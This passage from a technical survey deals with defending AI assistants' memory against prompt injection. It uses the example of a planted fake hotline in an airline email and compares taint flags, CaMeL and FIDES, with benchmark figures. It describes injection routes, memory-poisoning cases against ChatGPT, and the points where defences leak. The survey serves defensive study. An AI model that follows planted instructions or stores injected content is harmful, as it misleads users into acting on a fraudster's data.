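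The strict rule may be hard to enforce. The application on the user's device can detect a paste, but a server that receives only the finished message can't identify which words were pasted. The application has to mark the pasted text and send that mark with the message. Without it, the harness must treat the whole message as trusted or treat all of it as untrusted, including the sentence in which the user states her seat preference.

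**A prompt pre-filled by a link** looks even more like typed text. Some assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a message already in the input box. The user can read the message before she sends it, but whoever made the link wrote it, and if she expects a helpful shortcut she may send it without reading to the end. If the assistant sends the message automatically, she has approved only the click. Because the text came through a link, the harness should label it as external and treat it as the user's own only after she endorses it. A harness that labels text by input box would give the attacker the user's full authority.

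**Uploaded files** range from the user's own travel spreadsheet to a brochure from an unknown company. The harness can't tell the two apart, because anyone can edit the author's name in a file's properties. SAFE-Mem ranks attached files below the user's own sentences and treats any author's name inside them as ordinary content. This is less convenient than trusting the files for people who work mostly on their own documents, but they can still say "keep the settings in this document", which raises the rank of only the claims they refer to.

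**Images and screenshots** raise the same question, but their trustworthy parts are harder to separate. A screenshot can contain untrusted text even though it comes from the user's own device. If the airline's email was on her screen, the hotline is in the picture. Rehberger planted ChatGPT memories through an uploaded image. A harness can split an email record into parts with ordinary code, but splitting a picture takes a model that reads it, and text in the picture can manipulate that model. The safe choice is to give the whole image one low trust label. An assistant that operates a computer by taking screenshots would then be tainted almost from its first step.

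### Content that other people can write or change

Ownership is a poor basis for a label because the definition of untrusted content depends on who could have written or altered the text. Anyone with permission to edit the passenger's shared itinerary can add a line, even if she owns the document and only her family can open it. If the storage service reliably records who wrote each passage, a harness could use the revision history to trust the passages she wrote herself. If the service supplies only the finished text, the whole document takes the trust level of its least trusted editor.

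Calendar invitations are similar. The event appears alongside the user's own appointments, and she may have accepted it, but the organiser wrote the title and description, and accepting a meeting doesn't mean she vetted that text. The organiser may also be able to change the description later, so the harness should set the label when it reads the event, not when the user accepts it. Events that the user created alone can reasonably count as hers if the calendar service itself records the organiser and no one else can edit them.

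The argument for trusting a search result is the reputation of its site. A designer might trust pages on the airline's official website, which lists the real hotline, and distrust the rest. This works only if outsiders can't add text to the trusted pages, which rules out sites with reviews, comments or advertisements. A high ranking is weak evidence that a page can be trusted, because attackers can push their pages up the results. The user writing the query doesn't make the results trustworthy either, because strangers wrote them.

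The channel that is easiest to misjudge is an authenticated tool with fields that strangers can fill in. A bank's list of transactions comes from the bank over a secure connection. The bank sets the amounts, but whoever sent the money wrote the payment reference. Authentication shows which service delivered the record, but not who wrote each part of it. Xu and colleagues make this point about their "trusted tool" level, which means that the wrapper around the output is authenticated, not that the content is clean. If the tool has read external data, PPMF lowers the trust level of its output to match that data.

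Louck gives a rule for tools whose inner workings the harness can't inspect. Their output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into the call was trusted. This catches a reliable tool that repeats an attacker's input, but it would not catch untrusted text already stored in the service. For example, a request for "my latest transactions" contains nothing suspicious, yet the reply may include a payment reference written by a stranger. The designer has to either keep such a tool off the approved list or mark the reference as a separate, untrusted field. PerMIT treats all tool output as untrusted, so even the bank's own figures need confirmation before the assistant can rely on them.

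### Memories and the assistant's own answers

A memory retrieved from the harness's own store can be trusted only if nothing untrusted has ever gone into the store, even though outsiders have no access to it. Louck tested an agent whose information tracking covered a single session and assumed memory was clean. Direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time, the same as with no defence. Jiang and colleagues caution that this result comes from one configuration and doesn't show that every system of that type would fail.

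A retrieved memory should therefore have the same label it had when it was stored, and the harness should keep that label outside the text. Louck ran his defence, TMA-NM, on top of Mem0, which rewrites facts as it stores them. The labels survived because they were in a separate record that Mem0 did not change. Planted memories led to harmful actions in 50% of episodes without the defence and in none of 96 episodes with it.

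The model's earlier answers can contain untrusted content even though the developer's own system produced them. For example, an answer about the airline's email may repeat the hotline. SAFE-Mem gives each answer the lowest authority of anything in the context that produced it, and Louck likewise treats notes drawn from untrusted sources as untrusted.

PerMIT is more permissive. Its planner, the model that chooses tool calls, can read back its own notes freely, although they can't authorise a sensitive action. This is safe because outside text reaches the planner only after confirmation, so its notes can't contain an unapproved hotline. In an ordinary assistant, where one model reads the email and writes the notes, the same rule would stop treating the hotline as untrusted as soon as the model summarised the email.

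### Labelling by tool, document or field

The simplest harness labels each tool as trusted or untrusted. If the inbox tool is untrusted, the harness treats everything from it as untrusted without inspecting any messages, and a designer can check the whole policy by reading a short list of labels. The drawback is that requesting the number of unread emails taints the session as much as opening a fraudster's message.

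Labels for each document allow some distinctions, for example between messages the passenger sent to herself and messages from others. Labels for each field go further. An email record mixes information from the user's own mail server with text from the sender:

| Part of the record | Who sets it | Reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| Time received | The user's mail server | Trusted |
| Date in the header | The sender's software | Untrusted |
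| Result of the signature check | The user's mail server | Trusted |
| Sender's name and address | The sender's software | Untrusted, except for a domain that the signature confirms |
| Subject and body | The sender | Untrusted |

The signature is a cryptographic mark added by the sending domain's server. A valid signature shows that the airline's domain sent the message, but not that the airline's staff wrote every line. If the fraudster got his number into a genuine notice through a passenger comment field, the signature would still be valid.

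PerMIT makes a similar division on its confirmation screen. One zone shows facts the harness can verify, such as the channel, the timestamps and the result of the signature check. Another zone shows sender names and subject lines, marked as unverified. Jiang and colleagues add that a true timestamp can still reflect an attacker's choice, since the attacker decides when to send the email. Strictly speaking, a memory entry that records when an email arrived therefore doesn't satisfy noninterference.

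Field labels help only if the harness also controls which fields the model sees. Once the message body is in the context, the session is tainted, even if the timestamp next to it is trusted. A tool that returns only the time received and the verified domain could leave the session untainted. This isn't enough for the airline passenger, because the departure time and the hotline are both in the body.

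Li and colleagues label individual sentences, and their results show that labelling coarser units can keep an assistant from recalling what users asked it to remember. They compared SAFE-Mem with their implementation of Louck's rule, which withheld every memory derived from external content. On GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time with no defence, 2.6% under SAFE-Mem and 2.7% under the coarser rule. But when users had explicitly asked the assistant to remember something, it could later recall it in 75.9% of cases with no defence, 86.3% under SAFE-Mem and only 9.6% under the coarser rule. Most of these requests had reached the assistant together with outside text, so the label for the outside text also covered the user's words.

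SAFE-Mem avoids this by extracting what the user asked to keep with a model that receives only her sentences, not the email. The seat preference would keep her full authority even if she stated it while the email was open. A model still has to judge which of her sentences are requests to remember, and its judgements matched human labellers' 84% of the time.

The benchmark deliberately pairs requests with outside documents, so it probably overstates the loss for someone who mostly chats. It better represents an assistant that checks the inbox and calendar at the start of every session, where giving each tool a single trust label would taint nearly everything. The coarse rule did better on one measure, holding attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for SAFE-Mem. Louck's own tests showed no loss of legitimate actions, but they measured whether the agent could carry out properly confirmed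 actions, not whether it could recall what a user had told it.

Loosening the rule can let attacks through. When Li and colleagues applied Louck's rule only to security-relevant values, such as the recipient of a payment, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. In the airline passenger's case, a looser rule might trust any email with a valid signature from the airline. The assistant would then save the new departure time directly to memory, along with a hotline that came through the comment field.

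### Missing and wrong labels

Xu and colleagues tested how well PPMF works when its records are incomplete or false. They built 726 scenarios from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a test suite in which assistants use banking, travel, messaging and office tools. In 629 of them, a memory from an external source pushed the assistant towards a harmful action. The other 97 contained a legitimate action that the user had confirmed. They then deleted or falsified a fixed share of the records.

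| Change to the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Origin missing in 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Origin missing in 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing in 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Origin, confirmation and risk each missing in 10% | 0% | 82.5% |
| External origin changed to user history in 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged in 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
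| Risky action marked as harmless in 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records make the assistant less useful but not less secure. PPMF treats data without a recorded origin as "unknown", the lowest trust level, and assumes that the user confirmed nothing and that the action is as risky as possible. The assistant then refuses some actions it should take, but the user can usually fix this by confirming again.

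False records are worse because PPMF cannot detect them. When one record in ten was wrong, roughly one attack in ten succeeded. Xu and colleagues exclude forged records from PPMF's guarantees. They recommend logs that nobody can rewrite and confirmations tied to a specific target.

Changing "external" to "user history" looks harmless in the table only because PPMF requires a recorded confirmation before any risky action, and user history does not count as confirmation. A memory write block has no second check like this. If the harness mistakes the fraudster's email for the user's own history, the session stays at high integrity and the hotline goes into memory as a trusted entry.

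The percentages also understate what an attacker could do. The errors they measure are spread over many scenarios, but a mistake in a real harness would more likely affect one channel every time, such as a calendar tool that the designer wrongly listed as trusted. An attacker who discovers the mistake can send all the planted text through that tool.

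## Refusing memory writes for the rest of the session

The memory write block depends on one fact about a session: whether anything untrusted has entered its context. The harness keeps this fact as a true-or-false flag and checks it at every memory write. Apart from the list of untrusted channels, the rule takes only a few lines:

```
on session start:
    tainted = false

on tool call (tool, arguments):
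    if tool can return untrusted content:
        tainted = true            # set before the tool runs
    run the tool and add its output to the context

on memory write (change):         # add, update or delete
    if tainted:
        refuse
    else:
        apply the change
```

The code never sets `tainted` back to false. Uploaded files and images reach the context without a tool call, so the code that receives them must set the flag too. Updates and deletions count as writes because an attacker can also do harm by deleting the airline's real hotline from memory.

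Das and colleagues call this rule "no-untrusted-write", and their attacks succeeded 0 to 5% of the time under it. Their appendix describes how the flag should behave in a related policy that blocks outgoing email instead of memory writes. A session becomes tainted once the assistant calls a source tool or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted until it ends.

The harness sets the flag once the model has been exposed to untrusted text, whether or not the text had any effect. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), a study of injections that spread from one assistant to another, treats every exposure as contamination because nobody can determine in general whether a text the model has read influenced its later decisions. The paper makes an exception for "opaque" reads, in which an ordinary program examines a file and returns only a bounded result, such as an error code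 or a hash. For example, the harness would not need to set the flag when a tool only checks whether an attachment is a valid PDF.

A model can also request several tools in one step. If it asks to open the email and save the seat preference at the same time, it wrote the preference before seeing the email, so the harness can safely carry out the memory write first. If the harness runs the inbox tool first, it will then refuse the write and lose the preference for no security benefit.

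### Where the check goes

Das and colleagues added the check to each of their four memory designs, at the point where text would enter storage.

| Design | What normally writes to memory | What happens once the session is tainted |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The model calls the memory tool | The tool silently does nothing |
| Automatic extraction | A second model extracts facts from each turn | The harness skips the extraction |
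| Retrieval over past conversations | The harness cuts up and indexes the transcript | The harness skips the indexing |
| Running history | The harness appends each turn to the history | The harness appends nothing |

With an explicit list, the model chooses when to write, so it can save the seat preference before it opens the inbox. Automatic extraction normally runs after the exchange, when the inbox tool has already set the flag. Because the airline passenger put her whole request in one message, the harness discards her preference along with the email, even though she typed it before the assistant read the email. A harness could avoid this by extracting facts from her message before the main model does anything.

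### One unguarded path

The block works only if every channel that carries untrusted content sets the flag and every memory write checks it. If one channel or write is missed, the hotline can enter memory as a trusted entry. Because every stored entry is supposed to be clean, a simple version of the block doesn't label entries, so later sessions load the hotline without setting the flag.

ChatGPT had a gap of this kind. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reports Radware's finding that ChatGPT normally could not use memory in the same chat as connectors, which link it to applications such as Gmail. However, the shared file in Radware's attack could still change ChatGPT's memory. A fix followed in December, about three months after Radware reported the problems.

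Background processes are easy to miss because they may run outside any conversation. A process that turns a user's mail into memories without opening a chat has no session flag to check. Under a strict write block, the harness would have to treat that process as tainted from the start, so the process could never write a trusted entry.

### Turn, session or helper

A harness could clear the flag each time the user sends a new message, on the assumption that the user is back in control. This is unsafe because the email is still in the context, along with everything the model wrote after reading it. An attacker can write an instruction for the model to follow on a later turn.

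Zha and Wang let a contaminated model regain its permissions only after a context reset or a decision made outside the model, such as a deterministic check or the user's explicit approval. The model can never clear its own output, because anything it writes while contaminated counts as tainted, including an assurance that an email it read was harmless.

The flag belongs to the context, which is not always the same as the chat on the screen. In some chat applications, editing an earlier message starts a new branch of the conversation. If the branch begins before the assistant opened the email, the harness can leave the flag unset for that branch, provided it rebuilds the context from the earlier messages alone.

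Some assistants hand browsing or email to a sub-agent, a helper model with its own context. The sub-agent can have its own flag, so the main session stays unflagged until the sub-agent returns its findings as free text.

*OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, shows how this separation can fail. ChatGPT passed web browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT, which could not access the user's memories. Tenable found that text planted on a website, for instance in a comment section, could still lead ChatGPT to store memories. A helper without memory access can pass untrusted text to a model that has that access. A tainted session can also taint a helper by writing its instructions, so the harness has to start that helper as tainted.

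### Compaction and resumed chats

When a long session fills the context window, a harness may compact it by having the model summarise the older part and continuing from the summary. The email disappears from the context, but the summary may state the hotline as a plain fact, the same laundering that Louck describes in stored notes. The flag must therefore survive compaction, so the harness should keep it outside the text that the model summarises. The flag should also stay set if the harness drops the oldest text without summarising it, because the assistant's later replies may repeat what was in the email.

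Reopening an old chat brings its context back, so the harness has to save the flag with the transcript and restore it. Any process that reads old chats needs the flag as well. On ChatGPT, memory can draw on a conversation long after it took place:

- If a user turns memory on, OpenAI may create memories from chats already in her history.
- A temporary chat creates no memories, but saving it turns it into a regular chat that can personalise later answers.
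- Messages in a locked chat don't personalise regular chats, but the full conversation may feed memory after the user permanently unlocks it.

A flag held only in the running program would be gone by then. If a chat has no flag, perhaps because it is older than the rule, the harness can search the chat's record for calls to untrusted tools. If the record is incomplete, the harness should assume the chat is tainted.

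### Earlier writes and refusal notices

Anything the assistant saved before the first untrusted read can stay. A harness that extracts memories at the end of a session can keep the same material by giving the extracting model only the part of the transcript before that read. Excluding the whole session would be simpler, but then a single web search in the afternoon would prevent the harness from saving any preferences the user had mentioned that morning.

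Das and colleagues made their memory tool fail silently, which is fine for an experiment. In a product, the model would get no sign that the write had failed, so it would probably tell the passenger that it had saved her preference. She might not find out until the assistant booked her a window seat. The memory tool should return an error so that the model doesn't report a success.

The harness should also show the user its own notice. A model that has read the fraudster's email may not describe the refusal accurately, and the hidden line might get it to ask her to type in the hotline herself. The notice can use fixed wording, such as "Memory is off in this chat because the assistant opened your inbox". With automatic extraction, a separate notice for every skipped fact would annoy the user, so a permanent indicator in the chat window makes more sense.

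### Notes, configuration files and calendars

A rule that covers only the official memory feature leaves other ways for text to return in a later session. An assistant may keep notes in a folder, edit its own configuration file or add events to a calendar. Zha and Wang call such stores persistent carriers. Their list also includes scheduled task files, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs.

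The harness needs to guard each of these stores, either by refusing writes from a tainted session or by allowing them and treating later reads as untrusted. If it does neither, a tainted session can use the store as a second, unguarded memory.

Zha and Wang choose different rules for different stores, according to how the text returns and how much disruption a restriction would cause.

| Store | When the model sees it again | Rule |
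|---|---|---|
| Files that define the agent's identity and policies | Automatically, at the start of a session | The agent can never write to them, and administrators update them through a separate trusted channel |
| State of a current task | Automatically, while the task is running | The agent may write for a limited time, but the text can't set future tool calls or permissions |
| Long-term memory | Automatically, in later sessions | Free-form text goes to a separate store that the harness doesn't load |
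| Ordinary files in the workspace | When the agent opens them | A contaminated agent may write to them, and the harness marks the result as tainted |

The rule for ordinary files still lets the assistant do tasks such as reading ten web pages and writing a report. The harness saves the report with a taint mark and later shows it to a model only if the session has given up permission for high-risk actions, which include writing trusted memory. An ordinary program can parse or compile a marked file at any time, as long as it returns only a bounded result.

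These protections depend on what Zha and Wang call complete mediation, meaning that every relevant read and every high-risk action goes through the harness. This is difficult to achieve when a coding assistant has a command line, because the assistant can change a file in many ways without using the official file tool. If its memory is a folder of text files, the harness also has to block command-line access to that folder.

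Calendars need particular care because the assistant acts through the user's account. Suppose it reads the airline's email and creates an event called "Flight, call this number to rebook". The calendar service records the passenger as the organiser, so a harness that trusts events the user created alone would then load the fraudster's number as if she had written it. The harness can prevent this by treating all calendar reads as untrusted, or by keeping its own record of the events that tainted sessions created. The same problem arises when the assistant emails her a note and the harness trusts messages she has sent to herself.

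In a shared workspace, a taint mark kept by one harness doesn't protect a colleague's assistant if it opens the same document under a harness that can't read the mark. Either the mark has to stay attached to the file, or every harness has to treat the shared workspace as untrusted.

### Storing only the user's messages

Das and colleagues also tested a "user-prompt-only" defence, which doesn't need a flag. It lets the user's messages into memory and keeps out the assistant's replies and everything that tools return. For automatic extraction, the harness gives the extracting model only the user's messages. The same restriction applies to the index used for retrieval over past conversations and to a running history.

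This rule suits the airline passenger better than the write block does. Her message contains the seat preference, so the assistant can save it even after opening the inbox. The assistant can't save the hotline, which appears only in the email and perhaps in its own reply. For the same reason, it can't save the departure time, which she asked it to remember but didn't type. The rule also keeps the assistant from saving its own useful work, such as a plan for the coming weeks that the user expects it to recall later.

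The harness has to remove the assistant's words from everything the extracting model sees. Mem0 supplies that model with a conversation summary, and if the summary drew on the assistant's replies, the hotline could return through it.

Pasted text is another gap. If the passenger copies the whole email into the chat, the harness stores the hotline along with her request unless it labels pasted text separately, as Jiang and colleagues do.

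The rule is unsound for an explicit list. In the other three designs, ordinary code selects the user's messages by their role in the transcript, which an email can't change. With an explicit list, the model writes each note itself after reading everything in the context. It can call the memory tool to save the hotline number as something the user wanted to keep. The harness receives only the finished note, which doesn't show whose words it came from. Das and colleagues therefore mark this combination as "undefined" and leave it out of their tests.

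One possible fix is to accept a note only if it copies the user's typed words exactly. This would keep out the hotline, but a manipulated model could still choose which words to copy. For example, it could save "never book me an aisle seat" as "book me an aisle seat".

### Two products that restrict memory

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and use connected applications for its user, with memory turned off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists this decision among its measures against prompt injection and adds that the company may revisit it. The stated purpose was to stop injections from stealing data already in memory, and the card does not mention planted memories. Turning memory off also protects against planted memories, but unlike a session flag, it applies even when the agent has read nothing untrusted. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT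 agent* now directs users to a replacement, ChatGPT Work.

Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a setting closer to the write block, named `disable_on_external_context`. *Memories*, part of the Codex documentation, says that when the setting is on, Codex doesn't generate memories from any conversation that used external context. External context includes web search, tool search, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to outside services. The setting excludes the whole conversation, including anything the user said before the first search.

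According to *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), an independent guide, both the option and the memory feature itself are off by default. With the settings shown in the guide, a conversation must be idle for six hours before Codex considers it for memory, so Codex needs a lasting record of whether the conversation used external context. A complete version of the rule would also have to cover untrusted text that a coding assistant meets without a search or an MCP tool, for example when the user asks it to work on code downloaded from a stranger.

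Protection against prompt injection doesn't always extend to memory. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, restricts several features that could leak information but leaves memory unchanged, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*.

### The airline email under the block

When the assistant calls the inbox tool for the airline passenger, the harness sets the flag before the email arrives. It then refuses to save the hotline, the departure time or the seat preference.

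If she asks next week for help with rebooking, the assistant won't have the fraudster's number in memory. But the block doesn't protect her in the current session. If the assistant includes the hotline in its reply, she may call it straight away.

To save the departure time and the seat preference, the passenger has to open a new session and type them in. This takes little effort if a notice has told her that the writes failed.

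Losing the seat preference is harder to justify than losing the departure time, because she typed the preference herself. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, makes this objection to labelling whole sessions. Its example is a session containing a trusted preference, a secret email and an untrusted web excerpt. If every item gets the session's worst label for both trust and secrecy, the preference becomes untrusted and secret, and most of the session's memory becomes unusable. *AgentKernel* instead labels each memory item separately.

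A separate label would let the assistant save the passenger's aisle preference as trusted while still blocking the hotline. But the harness would need evidence that the preference came only from her message, and it can't get that from a note written by a model that had the fraudster's email in its context.

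## Tracking individual values with CaMeL, FIDES and related systems

The write block stops the assistant from saving the seat preference that the passenger typed herself, because the model that writes the note has also read the email. Checking each argument of a tool call separately doesn't help. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal model of AI agents with an email tool whose subject and body must be trusted. An ordinary agent that has read untrusted text would fail that check every time.

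The harness can label the seat preference as trusted if the model that writes it never reads the email. Several systems make this possible by splitting the assistant into parts and labelling each value that passes between them.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two language models. The planner, which he called the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return data. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs both models and passes data between them.

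The airline request would go through four steps:

1. The planner asks for the airline's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the planner only the name of the variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the new departure time in `$VAR1`.
3. The controller inserts the email into that question, runs the quarantined model, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
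4. The planner asks the controller to save `$VAR2` to memory and show it to the user.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call the memory tool. Willison let the planner see the quarantined model's output only when ordinary code could check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because an attacker can still trick a user into pasting untrusted text into her request. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes another weakness, in which an attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. For example, the quarantined model might answer the question about the departure time with "call this number to rebook", and the controller would save that sentence in step 4.

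### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) adds labels to the two-model design. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing very little progress in two and a half years.

CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a complete program before the assistant reads anything untrusted. The program is written in a restricted form of Python and fixes the tool calls and how data moves between them. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it can't define its own functions or use recursion. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from free text, it calls the quarantined model like a function.

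CaMeL's interpreter attaches two records to every value. *Sources* lists where the value came from, and *Readers* lists who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their sources, so a sentence that combines the user's words with a time from the email has both the user and the email as sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a data flow that breaks the policy (*PolicySniff*, 2026).

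### A policy for saving memories

The planner might write the following program for the airline request. The syntax is simplified, and both the program and the policy after it are illustrations, not code from CaMeL.

```
save_memory("Prefers aisle seats")
email = get_latest_email("airline")
time  = ask_quarantined_model("New departure time?", email)
save_memory("New departure time: " + time)
```

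A strict policy for the memory tool needs to check only the sources:

```
trusted = {user, developer}

policy for save_memory(note):
    if every source of note is in trusted:
        allow
    else:
        deny
```

Text that the planner writes into the program counts as the user's, because the planner has read only her request and the developer's instructions.

| Value | Sources | May the program save it? |
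|---|---|---|
| "Prefers aisle seats" | User | Yes |
| `email` | Inbox, sender | No |
| `time` | User's question, inbox, sender | No |
| "New departure time: " + `time` | User, inbox, sender | No |

Under this policy, the assistant saves the seat preference, which the session-wide block prevented. The order of the calls doesn't matter, because the preference would still have the user as its only source even if the program read the email first.

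The hotline can't reach memory. The program contains no call to save it, and the email can't add one. If the quarantined model returns the hotline instead of the departure time, the answer still carries the email's label, so the policy denies the write. The same policy also stops the assistant from saving the real departure time, so the passenger gets only one of the two things she asked for.

A policy can set different trust requirements for different arguments of a tool call. The email tool in *The LLMbda Calculus* accepts a recipient's address taken from an untrusted email as long as the subject and body are trusted. A memory tool with separate fields for a note and a reference to the email it concerns could likewise require only the note to be trusted. This works only if the assistant doesn't read the reference as part of the note in later sessions.

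The *Readers* record offers less protection here. It would stop the assistant from forwarding a private email to someone outside the list, but a fraudster who plants a hotline number isn't trying to read anything. The record matters more when an assistant's users share one memory, because saving a note can expose it to a colleague.

### Data dependence and control dependence

In the program above, the email can affect a note only by supplying some of its text. This is *data dependence*. An email can also affect whether a program saves a note at all, which is *control dependence*. Suppose the passenger adds, "If it now leaves before eight, remember that I need a taxi." The planner would write:

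```
if leaves_before_eight(time):
    save_memory("Needs a taxi to the airport")
```

Every word of the note comes from the user, so a policy that tracks only data dependence allows the write, even though the fraudster who sent the email decides whether it happens. The harm is limited here because he can only cause a note that the user wrote to be saved. If the program instead picked one of a hundred notes based on the email's contents, he could choose which one to save.

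Errors create control dependence even without an explicit `if`. If the email makes the quarantined model return something that isn't a time, a later step may fail and stop the program before it saves a seat preference to memory. The fraudster would then have changed the user's trusted memory without writing anything to it, which noninterference forbids.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated both kinds of leak in their own system, with one attack through an indirect dependency and another through an error that the attacker triggers. These attacks concern secrecy, because an observer learns something about private data from what the program does next. CaMeL has a stricter mode to deal with them, in which the interpreter also passes labels along control dependencies. In that mode, the taxi note would inherit the email's label from the condition, and the memory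 policy would refuse it. A third attack would measure how long a step takes, but *PolicySniff* points out that this requires a clock, which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't let programs access.

Stricter tracking brings back some of the overblocking that CaMeL was meant to avoid. To cover errors fully, if the email could cause a step to fail, the interpreter has to treat everything after that step as dependent on the email. The system would then refuse to save a seat preference at the end of the program, much as it does under the session flag. A good planner can avoid this by saving the user's own facts first.

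Python makes such dependencies harder to find. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes its error handling, its loose treatment of data types, and features that let a program inspect itself, and recommends a small language built for security. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents TACIT, which checks the agent's code before it runs. It uses Scala's type system to ensure that a function applied to protected data can't print it, write it to a file or send it over the network. This lets agents write ordinary functions, including recursive ones.

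### FIDES

CaMeL has to plan before it reads untrusted content. FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, as most assistants do, and hides untrusted results from the model that makes the choice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as implementations of Willison's pattern.

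FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers. When two pieces are combined, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. For integrity,

T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

which is the low-water mark in different notation. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both.

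The planner's context also has a label. In a basic version of the design, the harness adds each tool result to the context and joins the result's label to the context's label, so the first untrusted result changes the context's label to U. This version behaves like the session flag. FIDES checks each field of a result before the planner sees it. If a field would lower the context's trust, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner the variable's name instead.

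When the passenger's assistant opens the email, the planner might therefore receive the time the message arrived at her own mail server, with a name such as `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the text. Willison's controller would have hidden the whole result. With FIDES, the planner can use the trusted fields and stay at T.

The planner can use a hidden variable in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES replaces the name with the contents just before the call and keeps the label of the contents.
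- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the label.
- It can inspect the variable, which puts the contents into the context and lowers the context's label.

Before a tool runs, FIDES checks the label of the call itself, which comes from the context in which the planner chose it, and the labels of the arguments. Costa and colleagues' policy for consequential actions allows a call only if

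ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument *n*) = T

Their main experiments used a weaker version, which checks only ℓ(call). They did not test a memory-writing tool, but applying both versions to `save_memory` shows how much the choice of version matters.

| Call | Label of the call | Label of the note | Checking the call only | Checking the note as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save "Prefers aisle seats", with the email hidden | T | T | Allowed | Allowed |
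| Save the variable that holds the departure time | T | U | Allowed | Refused |
| Save "Prefers aisle seats", after inspecting the email | U | U | Refused | Refused |
| Save the hotline, after inspecting the email | U | U | Refused | Refused |

Checking only the call ensures that the planner was in a trusted context when it decided to write a memory. It doesn't control what the note contains, so if a quarantined model answers with the hotline, the hotline is saved under the heading "departure time". Costa and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of an email that manipulates the quarantined model into returning an empty summary, and they suggest requiring trusted arguments where that matters. A memory tool needs this stricter check because later sessions will rely on the argument.

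FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, a weaker property than noninterference that rules out direct flows of data but allows leaks through the choice and order of tool calls. The FIDES paper describes full noninterference as too restrictive to be practical. One of its examples shows how a similar indirect flow can affect integrity. The example uses a simpler planner that also hides untrusted results in variables but has no quarantined model. A user asks the assistant to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The variables hide the text of each message, but the planner can see how many messages each channel returns. Anyone who can post to a channel could therefore change the planner's choice, even though the planner never reads the post.

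### Results on AgentDojo

Both teams tested their systems on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo's four environments. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for o3 with no defence, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues' results are more useful for judging the session flag, because they tested both FIDES and the basic planner with the same policies. The basic planner tracks one label for the whole context, so comparing the two shows how much tracking individual values helps. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs.

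| Planner and model | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One context label, GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| No policy, o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| One context label, o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the single-label planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It did worse on travel, where many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak nothing private. The single label rarely blocked anything there, while FIDES still had to work through variables, and GPT-4o often confused their names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the context's label. The improvement with o1 suggests that newer models would lose fewer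 tasks, though neither system would recover tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as the many banking tasks that tell the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The type of task also matters. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that need the same tool calls whatever the data is from tasks in which the planner must see some data before choosing its calls. Saving a departure time is an example of the first type, even though a quarantined model has to find the time. Saving a note about a taxi only if the flight leaves early is an example of the second. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks are of the second type, compared with only 5% of the office tasks.

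To test security, the researchers paired the user tasks with AgentDojo's 36 injection tasks, using an attack in which the attacker knows the assistant's tools. Without a policy, the basic planner carried out 152 injections. FIDES without a policy carried out 21, because its planner could still inspect untrusted variables and act on them. With the policies on, they counted none for either planner.

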